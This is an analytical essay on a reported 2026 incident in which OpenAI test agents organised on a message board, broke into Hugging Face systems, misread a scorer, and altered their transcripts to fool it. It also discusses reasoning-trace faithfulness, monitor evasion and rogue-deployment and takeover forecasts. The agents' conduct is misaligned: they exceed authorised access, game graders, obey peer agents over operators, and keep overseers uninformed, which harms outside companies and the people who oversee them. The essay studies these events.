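The July test contained many more such tasks. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, so each of those was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)).

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their environment and join the board the longer they worked. Chance alone could explain part of this. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying something out of bounds in any given round, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10% over 100 rounds and 95% over 3,000, even if its aim never changes. But OpenAI describes agents turning to out-of-bounds methods *more* often as a run went on, which suggests that repeated failure also had an effect. In either case, an operator who watches an agent behave well for an hour learns little about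 what it will do over a week. Developers are unlikely to give up persistence, since it is much of what makes agents useful on long jobs.

Instructions still matter. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the attack, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging for ordinary customers, and it suggests that the bare instructions used in the tests left out a lot. But it doesn't reveal the models' disposition, because a model that cares about staying within limits would behave better once someone stated them, and so would a model that took the fuller instructions as a sign of what the grader was checking.

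OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. That combination may have been rare even though its individual parts were not. OpenAI says that faults in its systems make it difficult to ensure that every training task has a proper solution, and that it wants its models to be persistent.

### Whose intent a group's project expresses

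The third ingredient was other agents, which posted requests on the board. Many agents that found the board dropped their own tasks to carry out these requests. According to OpenAI, messages from peers "caused those models to deviate from their goal". Such an agent was still instructed to solve its own task, but it was pursuing a goal that came from another agent.

Some of the recruits on the board agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs. This doesn't fit well with the theory that the agents were simply reward-seekers, because a classic reward-seeker, as Redwood Research describes it, wants a high reward in the current run. Perhaps an agent with an impossible task and hardly any budget left had nothing to lose. Or perhaps the habit of cooperating, which training had rewarded separately, was stronger than the desire for reward. Investigators' later counts of the agents'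 written motives are also relevant, but the recruits' actions already suggest that a single disposition doesn't explain everything.

It is also unclear whose intent the attack on Hugging Face expressed. OpenAI wrote all of the agents' starting instructions, but none mentioned a joint project. The agent that handed out hundreds of assignments was responsible for only about a tenth of those on the board. Other agents continued the attack after its coordinators stopped on 12 July, so it did not depend on them.

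On the philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account, people share an intention when each of them intends the joint result, their plans fit together, and they all know this about one another. The agents that argued over holds and vetoes come fairly close to meeting these conditions, if agents can intend anything. A recruit that ran one experiment and sent back the result may not have known what the result was for, so many of the agents that contributed to the project didn't share the intention behind it.

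Dennett's approach gives a simpler answer, which is to ascribe the aim to whatever has behavior that the aim helps to predict. After 12 July, someone trying to predict the next attempt on Hugging Face would have done better to read the board than to study any one agent, so the aim belonged to the group. This doesn't mean the group had a mind. Its plans were in the store's files, where a newly started agent could pick them up.

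A leaderless human group usually contains people with different motives, some of whom may object. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the same model and so had the same disposition, though they did disagree about tactics. If that disposition made one stuck agent willing to attack an outside company, it probably made most of the others willing too, so adding more agents to the board would not have added an independent check.

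## What can be learned afterwards about an agent's motives

When OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, it said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test they were taking, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A month later, the outside investigators said most of the attacking agents had instead wanted to learn more about the scorer so that they could undermine it, "not to get answer keys", as Ajeya Cotra of METR put it in a passage that Platformer quotes. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but a log of those actions would look much the same with either motive. The investigators could identify the motive more accurately because they had read what the agents wrote while planning the attack.

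### Actions, messages, traces and experiments

An agent's actions are the hardest evidence to dispute, but they usually fit several aims. An agent that downloads other agents' records may want to copy a solution or to see how the scorer treated them. Actions are most informative when an agent has to give up one thing to get another, because its choice then depends on which it values more.

Messages are evidence of what an agent wanted others to do or believe. Recruiters on OpenAI's message board wrote to persuade, and appealing to the good of the group can help with that whether or not the writer cares about it. For most of the attack, any agent could also post under any name.

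The agents seem to have thought that their reasoning traces had no such audience. A trace can show what an agent believed, which options it considered and why it rejected some of them, but it may leave out the deciding factor.

Only an experiment can change one condition and keep the rest the same. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. METR also wants them to search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, to remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour goes away. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. An experiment shows what a model tends to do in the conditions the researchers set up, but that may not explain why a particular agent acted as it did in July.

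Greenblatt and the two METR staff members had actions, messages and traces to work with, but they could not experiment on the main model.

### What the agents wrote as they joined

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the busiest hour. An AI model read the transcripts and tagged every motive it found, so one agent could have several.

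| Motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, an average of between three and four motives per agent. At least 86 agents must have had both of the two most common motives (97 + 89 − 100), and at least 18 of the 21 that spoke of helping peers also wanted information about the scorer. When the model had to pick one primary motive for each agent, it chose information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Greenblatt warns that these two are often hard to tell apart. Cotra's summary seems right for most of the agents, but OpenAI's first account had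 some basis.

Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them. One agent, which later coordinated much of it, reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left and could help the others. PHASEONE[big], which had handed out hundreds of assignments, had a more specific reason. It thought Hugging Face's systems might also host the practice targets, which would let the group swap in easier ones. The agents it sent to check found no connection, and PHASEONE[big] then appears to have lost interest in the attack. If it stopped because that benefit had disappeared, this is strong evidence of its motive, but the transcript ends soon afterwards and the agent may simply have run out of budget.

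The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully. Their sample also comes from a single hour, shortly after the board had confirmed that the attack worked, so the agents that started the attack may have had different reasons from those in the sample.

### A check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could get the right answer to any of their tasks. They then kept working for days and attacked another company, and someone who saw only their actions would have struggled to explain why.

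The agents did this because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended weakness. Their instructions said that an agent would fail if it did not use that weakness, and they inferred the check from the published paper about the test. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer by a forbidden route, because they expected the scorer to notice and disqualify it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

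People usually infer a motive by asking what aim would make an action sensible, and the answer depends on what the agent believed. The agents' wish to pass explains the attack only because they misunderstood the scorer. If they had understood it correctly, an investigator would have had to look for some further aim, such as gaining access for its own sake. Hugging Face's logs could not have revealed the false belief, which appeared only in the agents' traces and messages.

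If the agents had known the truth, most would presumably have submitted their answers and stopped. OpenAI would then have had a set of false passes and perhaps no reason to investigate them.

### What the agents knew, and whom they told

The agents generally understood that nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, though the investigators checked this in only 10 to 30 transcripts. In those, agents often described their own or other agents' behaviour as unintended, and the investigators found no agent that had decided the attack was part of its task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

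Such reservations occasionally changed what agents did. One agent recognised another's activity as malicious and stayed out of it. A second decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but went on using credentials it had no right to. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the third dropped the idea. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face keys and first extracted data with them. So at least some agents had limits, though an outsider would have had trouble predicting them.

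The investigators also searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, less than half a percent, and none of those agents told a human. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. None of them looked for a way to reach someone. Some agents instead raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

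The traces suggest that most agents hardly considered the people at OpenAI, so this silence was probably not secrecy. An agent that was hiding from people would probably have to think about them. Agents wrote frequently about getting past automated security checks and only rarely about being noticed by a human. At least 20% were interested in altering their own transcripts, but in the cases the investigators saw, the purpose was to fool the scorer. This isn't much more reassuring than deliberate concealment, since an agent that never thinks of its operator won't ask the operator for permission.

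### How far a reasoning trace can be trusted

These findings depend on the traces, and a trace can omit what drove a model's answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports how often this happened in tests. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where picking a planted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to pick it more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings their traces mentioned this exploit in fewer than 2% of cases.

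However, copying a hinted answer takes no working out, so a model doesn't need to write about it. Later in 2025, METR repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to decode, and the models nearly always wrote those steps down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that when a harmful task was too hard to do without written reasoning, models needed a lot of help to keep a monitor from noticing. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports that models are much worse at following instructions about how to write their reasoning than at following similar instructions about their final answers.

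The attack on Hugging Face involved a lot of reasoning, so the traces are probably good evidence of the agents' plans. They are weaker evidence of why an agent wanted a plan to succeed. An agent doesn't need to reason to prefer its own score to the group's success, or the reverse, so such a preference could influence everything it does without ever appearing in the trace. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested in 2026 acted to please a grader more often than they mentioned one. Because a motive can be missing from the trace, more than 21 of the 100 agents may have wanted to help their peers.

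These traces can be trusted to some extent. Agents tried to alter the record of their actions, but a search found none planning to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen their reasoning too. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning traces, and the investigators suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about them. Later traces may be less trustworthy. In October 2026, METR wrote of AIs that "start covering up evidence of misbehavior" and argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as any critical security system.

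### The terms of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first, they began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set, which they could check for completeness. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and changed their account considerably. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had altered entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the altered entries they found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed better ones.

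OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. So nobody could rerun that model in the same situation and change one thing at a time. The questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. METR had said in July that a thorough investigation should answer both.

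Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than the three investigators could read. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read them instead, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on that same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's act was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it answered that the first had perhaps made the act sound *too* worrying. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Such a bias matters most for the evidence that the agents were helping one another, because it would tend to make them look better intentioned than they were.

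OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators' private report had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from reasoning traces, but OpenAI allowed only thirty to be published, which is why many of the published excerpts are paraphrases. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

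Critics objected that an investigation on these terms could not be truly independent. The policy experts Arnold and Llerena wrote, in a piece quoted by Common Dreams, that as far as they know, the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and could work with groups like METR. Other critics pointed out that a company that chooses the dates, the questions and the data can also decide not to invite the same investigators next time.

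The investigators had conceded part of this in their report. They wrote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some of their decisions as they drafted the report and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment apart from the free computing, and they consider OpenAI's openness a strong precedent.

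The criticism is more serious for some findings than for others. OpenAI had little to gain from publishing that its agents knew they were out of bounds and carried on, so that finding is fairly secure. The findings that a behavior was absent, such as agents plotting to deceive people, are less secure. They depend on OpenAI having supplied the right transcripts and on GPT-5.6 Sol having detected any such behavior in them.

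### Passing the test or helping the group

Suppose an investigator is trying to determine whether a typical agent on the board wanted to pass its own test or to help the group. An observation helps to decide between these two hypotheses only if it is clearly more likely under one than under the other.

| Observation | If the agent wanted to pass | If it wanted to help | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
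| It sought information about the scorer | Expected | Expected, since this was the group's main project | Neither |
| It knew the attack was out of scope and joined anyway | Expected | Expected | Neither |
| It preferred work that also helped with its own task | Expected | Slightly surprising | Passing, weakly |
| It called off a group experiment to protect its own result | Expected | Surprising | Passing |
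| It gave away findings without asking for anything back | Rather surprising | Expected | Helping |
| It passed on its notes as its own run was ending | Surprising | Expected | Helping |
| It sacrificed its run, believing it was already disqualified | Possible, with little to lose | Expected | Helping, weakly |

The most common observations do not distinguish between the two hypotheses. Nearly every agent in the sample wanted information about the scorer, but an agent would want this whether it was acting for itself or for the others. The observations that do are mostly individual cases, and some support one hypothesis and some the other.

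An agent known as 49903 proposed an experiment that could give the board more information about the scorer but might cause the agent running it to fail its own task. Several agents with little budget left tried it, knowing that they would not be around for the results. 49903 planned to run its own version, but minutes before submitting its task, it estimated the risk to its result, decided that the benefit was too small, and called the experiment off. An agent that cared only about the group might have gone ahead, but it might also have decided that the board already had enough evidence.

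Another agent agreed to end its run for an experiment despite having a very large budget left. It hesitated at first because this would forfeit its chance of passing, but other agents urged it on, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent thought it was poisoned, which makes its sacrifice much weaker evidence that it wanted to help. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all agents that want to help would agree to such an experiment, but only one in twenty agents that want to pass would. Agreeing would then multiply the odds that an agent wanted to help rather than to pass by ten. But if one in four agents that want to pass would agree once they think they have already failed and have little to lose, agreeing would only double those odds. This holds even though the agent could in fact still have passed, because its choice depended on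 what it believed.

A third agent, KAM1196A, had promised to take part in a similar experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter reminded it that it was poisoned and that the results would help hundreds of others. In its trace, it wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have decided to go ahead, though the investigators aren't certain. Both motives appear in the same trace, so they may not be alternatives, contrary to the two hypotheses.

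The evidence best fits agents that mainly wanted to pass and became much more willing to help others once they thought they couldn't. This would explain why recruiters looked for agents that were poisoned or nearly out of budget. But many agents may instead have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective," and 25 of the 100 agents in the sample cited an assignment. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, which could explain this, but the question was outside the scope of the investigation. A helpful agent and an obedient one would behave alike on the board as long as the requests were good for the group.

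An experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher would give an agent a task it can solve and tell it truthfully how the scorer works, so that it is able to pass. Another agent would then ask for a favour that would make the first agent fail. An agent that wants to pass should refuse, while one that wants to help should often agree. In a second version, the favour would plainly harm the other agents, and only an obedient agent should still do it. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on the main model, but they could run it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available and also took part in the attack. However, GPT-5.6 Sol might recognise the set-up as a test, and its motives may differ from the main model's.

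## Whether unobserved operation is a distinct risk: the argument and the objections

As far as anyone can tell, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test. Each incident of 2026 also involved an ordinary failure, such as a badly isolated test, an exposed key or an alert that staff misjudged. So one could treat all of them as security problems that the lack of human awareness merely made worse.

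The argument that unobserved operation is a risk of its own kind has five premises:

1. While no responsible human knows what an agent is doing, nobody corrects its mistakes until their effects show up somewhere.
2. An agent that meets an obstacle looks for another way, so its code does not reveal its next step.
3. If nobody knows an agent's aim, nobody can predict what it will do or what would satisfy it.
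4. Agents work fast and in large numbers, so a great deal can happen before anyone finds out.
5. Stopping an agent takes someone who both knows about it and has the authority to stop it, and often no single person has both.

If all five are true, a small fault can grow into a large one before anyone intervenes, and fixing faults one at a time will not prevent this.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

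OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the company's software store on 26 June. For more than a week, nobody recognised any effect of this. Staff discovered it on 5 July only because the agents' traffic had overloaded the store the night before.

But ordinary software also fails when nobody is watching. For example, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new code in late July 2012 on the system that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an older function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but never deleted it, and a change in 2005 had left it unable to tell when an order was complete. On 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server turned the old function on, and it kept buying and selling,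 making 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Between 8:01 that morning and 9:30, when the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails about the error to a group of Knight's staff. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The firm therefore had a written record of the mistake almost an hour and a half before it lost any money, much as OpenAI had its agents' transcripts.

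The premise is true, but it isn't specific to AI. An automated trading system, like an AI agent, will keep repeating a mistake until somebody notices. If agents pose a distinct risk, the reason must lie in the other premises.

Another objection is that agents can't go unnoticed for long because they need computing power, which leaves traces. Somebody pays for the processors that run the model, and its requests pass through networks that keep logs. Such traces eventually exposed OpenAI's agents: first the overload on 4 July, then the unusual account activity on 19 July. This is a good reason to doubt that a large group of agents could operate unnoticed on the internet for years.

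This objection is weaker when applied to what happened in 2026. The agents in the July attack ran on computing power that OpenAI had set aside for their test, so there was no unexplained bill. A trace also helps only if somebody interprets it correctly, and the staff who investigated the overload did not.

### Agents that find another way

OpenAI had closed the known hole and had a clean store running on 6 July, but within two days agents had found another route to the internet. If Knight had disconnected its system from the market, the system could not have found another way to trade.

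Malware written by people is a closer comparison. The people who write it change it when defenders block it, and they usually work much harder to hide it than OpenAI's agents worked to hide from people. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the agents in the 2026 incidents as "incompetent at hiding their traces". For now, then, human-written malware is probably harder to find. But the people who adapt it know what it is for, and defenders can study their habits and the police can sometimes arrest them. OpenAI's agents adapted while nobody at the company knew what they were trying to do.

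In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh and Passi (2026) object to treating the agents' autonomy as the cause of the break-in. OpenAI had given each agent considerable freedom to choose how to do its task, which they call "delegated discretion". On their view, agents find new methods because their operator lets them choose their methods, and the operator could give them less choice. They are right that OpenAI decided how much freedom to give the agents. But an operator can't remove that freedom entirely and still have a useful agent, because the program would then be a script that follows a fixed list of steps.

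Some safeguards also depend less than others on predicting an agent's next step. Disconnecting a test machine from every network works whatever the agent tries, but closing one security hole helps only if the agent would have used that hole again. OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules" of intrusion. It recommends several overlapping, independent safeguards, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

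Even overlapping safeguards can fail when large numbers of agents try to get past them. Suppose that three independent safeguards each stop nine attempts in ten, so that one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. If 1,200 agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). On OpenAI's message board, an agent that found a successful method could post it for the rest to use.

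### Aims that nobody knows

A company whose files have been locked by criminals can usually assume that the criminals want money. Hugging Face could not assume it knew what the agents that attacked it in July wanted. OpenAI first explained that the agents wanted the solutions to their test, but anyone who accepted this would have been wrong about when they would stop. Nobody could have worked out what would satisfy the agents without reading what they wrote.

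However, nobody has shown that an agent had a long-term aim of its own. METR looked for evidence of one in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, by examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to. But METR knew of no agents, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The summer's incidents don't clearly change this, because the agents gained a great deal of access, but apparently to pass tests that would soon be over.

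This is a good reason to doubt that hidden agents are now waiting for a chance to act. Short-term aims also limit the damage, since an agent that is only trying to pass a test has little reason to continue once the test ends. But the agents were unpredictable even though their aim was modest. In June, few people would have guessed that a model trying to pass a test that involved hacking practice programs would break into Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked.

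Still, operators can predict some of what such agents will do. Agents were more likely to join the message board if their tasks were hard and they had worked for a long time. An operator could therefore use task difficulty and running time to decide which runs to watch, without knowing the agents' goals.

An agent's aim also matters when people investigate an incident. The SEC could explain Knight's failure completely, from the missed server to the disabled count of completed trades. But three investigators with about $400,000 worth of computing could not settle whether a typical agent on OpenAI's board was acting to pass its test or to help the other agents. An operator that can't explain why its agents did something will have trouble knowing whether it has fixed the problem.

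### Speed, numbers and exposure

Agents are slow by the standards of automation. Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second, while OpenAI's main message board received nearly ten messages a minute. But Knight's system repeated one mistake 4 million times, whereas the agents did many different things and built on one another's results. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

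A simple model shows how speed, numbers and lack of awareness combine:

exposure = agents × out-of-scope actions per agent per hour × detection delay in hours

The result is the number of out-of-scope actions that agents take before someone who can stop them recognises what is happening. In their busiest week on DseWiki, OpenAI's agents made about 13,000 edits, or about 77 an hour, all of them out of scope.

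That figure is already the product of the first two factors, so the calculation doesn't require the number of agents, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. There could have been 77 agents making one edit an hour, or 770 making one every ten hours. At a steady 77 edits an hour, a delay of one week allows about 13,000 edits and half a week allows about 6,500.

Halving the number of agents, or how often each one acts out of scope, would have the same effect as halving the detection delay. But fewer agents get less work done, and nobody yet knows how to make models reliably stay within their limits. The detection delay is often the easiest factor for an operator to reduce, which is a practical reason to study unobserved operation separately even if it isn't a distinct risk.

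In the wiki case, earlier detection would have helped more than the model suggests. The agents first edited the site on 24 May, and OpenAI seems to have noticed 28 days later. Of the nearly 17,000 edits, all but about 4,000 came in the busiest week, which began on 16 June. Noticing in half the time, on 7 June, could have prevented that whole week, and with it more than three-quarters of the edits. Earlier detection helps more than the model suggests whenever activity is growing. If the rate doubles every two days, for example, cutting the delay from eight days to four removes 80% of the exposure (1 − (2² − 1) ÷ (2⁴ − 1)).

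Earlier detection helps much less if the worst harm comes at the start. OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face attack nine days after the break-in began. Even if OpenAI had taken half as long, it would have been too late to help Hugging Face, which locked the agents out on the third day.

The model also leaves out severity, because it counts posting a list of links on a wiki and stealing a password as one action each. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests took only 19 out-of-scope actions, about one for every 700 edits made on the wiki that week. But one of those agents tried to get malicious code into software that strangers use, which could have done far more harm than all the edits combined. Multiplying the exposure by the average harm per action would account for severity, but that average would depend mostly on rare, severe actions, for which there are hardly any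 figures.

### Someone who knows and can act

In two cases, the agents carried on although somebody had noticed part of what they were doing. The moderator of the German wiki knew about the agents' pages but had no way to stop the agents. The staff who responded to OpenAI's alert on 27 June knew about the message board and advised that the run could continue.

Knight's experience suggests that having both knowledge and authority may not be enough. Senior staff saw a large volume of unwanted trades as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because the old function then started up on those servers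 too. To stop the trades, Knight needed either to know the cause or to have someone willing to switch everything off without knowing it.

OpenAI had a similar gap on 19 July, when agents read hundreds of stored secrets between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. The exposure model excludes this period because it covers only the time before recognition. Stopping agents also doesn't remove what they have left behind. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different model regained administrator access to the software store that same day by using material that earlier agents had left there.

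One objection is that unobserved operation is a problem with how companies are run and has little to do with AI. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect the design environment and management's decisions may end up making the company's defence for it.

The Knight case supports them. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in a live system. It fixed that fault but did not check whether its other systems could send wrong orders, and less than a year later one of them did. In July 2026, OpenAI repaired its store and restarted the test that had caused the trouble. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million for its poor controls without needing a theory of the software's goals.

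The objection seems right about much of the remedy. A company doesn't need to solve any problem in AI research to let the people who receive alerts stop a run. But those people will also have to judge whether closing a hole is enough, and for that they need to know something about how the models behave.

### What agents add

The table compares Knight's system and malware run by people with OpenAI's agents.

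| | Knight's system | Malware run by people | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can mistakes continue until their effects show? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it find new means when blocked? | No | Yes, when its authors change it | Yes, without help from a person |
| Who knows what it is for? | Anyone who reads the code | The attackers | Perhaps nobody |
| Can a lot happen before anyone finds out? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
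| Does stopping it take both knowledge and authority? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agents differ from the other two because they can change their methods when nobody knows what they are trying to achieve. This supports a narrower conclusion than the five premises are meant to establish. A lack of human awareness is harmless in itself, as with a forgotten backup script, but it becomes a distinct problem when the unobserved process can work around the controls meant to contain it.

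Even this narrower conclusion rests mostly on tests that lacked some of the usual safeguards. In experiments it calls preliminary, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, compared with the short, generic instructions it uses to test research models. It gives a similar figure for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI also tested an automatic reviewer that it offers to Codex customers, and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

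If a hundredfold reduction applied to the wiki agents, which OpenAI did not test in this way, it would cut their edits from 13,000 to 130. But "can drop" may describe the best result, and the number of agents matters just as much in the exposure model. All else being equal, a company that achieved this reduction but ran a hundred times as many agents for customers as it had in its tests would return to its original level of exposure.

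The result is more reassuring for customers than for developers. OpenAI says that research runs often lack the safeguards it uses in its products. A developer's most capable unreleased models may therefore have the fewest safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are generally sceptical of catastrophic predictions, concede that they had paid too little attention to the dangers of development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

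### How far apart the experts are

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". This is very close to unobserved operation. METR concluded that agents inside the AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

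METR based this partly on the agents' abilities. They could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. METR also had one of its researchers spend some weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning trace.

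The events of July fit this assessment fairly well. More than a thousand agents organised themselves without permission, but they couldn't withstand OpenAI's investigation once it began in earnest. However, METR's reassurance depends on an active investigation. Agents that are bad at hiding can still last a long time if nobody is looking for them, and for two months OpenAI's leaders recognised no reason to start an investigation.

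METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* separates the question of whether agents could do serious harm without being caught from the question of how misaligned they are. This division is sensible because a company could make progress on one but not the other.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation for METR, was much more alarmed. Speaking only for herself, she wrote in August that the attack felt more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was judging how far the attack had gone towards a takeover, not how likely one was. In the earlier cases, single agents edited test files or read answers they weren't supposed to see, whereas in the July attack a large group of agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual members.

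Cotra thinks that by about the end of February 2027 the leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. She finds it plausible that these agents could then draw in newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and gradually gain control of the company as people handed more work to AI. If governments and armies depended on the same AI systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power. Each step depends on the one before, and her February 2027 estimate covers only the first.

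Kapoor and Narayanan draw nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public, and provoked a fierce reaction, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. They think this supports their view that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for people to respond. They also reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, because they think it assumes an endless list of risks. They prefer to identify specific risks and defend against each, and they consider cyberattacks an urgent one.

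Much of this disagreement depends on why the agents hid so badly. Their failure would be encouraging if they had been trying to hide from people, but they altered their transcripts to fool the scorer. This supports Cotra's claim that they could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. However, METR found agents weak at tasks that required stealth, so these agents may have lacked the skill as well as the motive. METR's finding is from early 2026, and the models have improved since.

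In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). According to Field (2026, *'Sock puppets'*), he worries partly that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so they learn to game the grading.

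In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also estimates a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. If this estimate and his 10% estimate for a takeover cover the same period, and a takeover requires AI of that kind, they imply that he sees about a 30% chance that such an AI would take over (0.10 ÷ 0.33). He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

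Christiano's warning applies even if everyone knows exactly what the agents are doing. By "takeover" he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and that people are as powerless to stop them as a private individual would be to stop the American military. The five-premise argument assumes that a person with enough knowledge and authority could stop an agent, whereas Christiano is worried about a time when no one could. Unobserved operation might lead to that situation if agents used the time before discovery to become too strong to stop.

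In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree with Christiano that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They regard alignment as only one part of the defence. They think the most neglected part is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

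The exposure model leaves out how much harm each action does, and this is mostly what resilience affects. Hugging Face locked the agents out a week before OpenAI knew whose they were, and the open-source maintainer in the British tests refused suspicious code without knowing that an AI had written it. These defences worked while the agents' operators were still unaware. They would be of little use against systems that nobody could stop, so it matters a great deal whether such systems are a year or two away.

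Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents had produced. Keeping a deployment hidden for months from people actively looking for it would be a long, open-ended task. The agents in July kept their projects going for less than a week and left most of the records intact.

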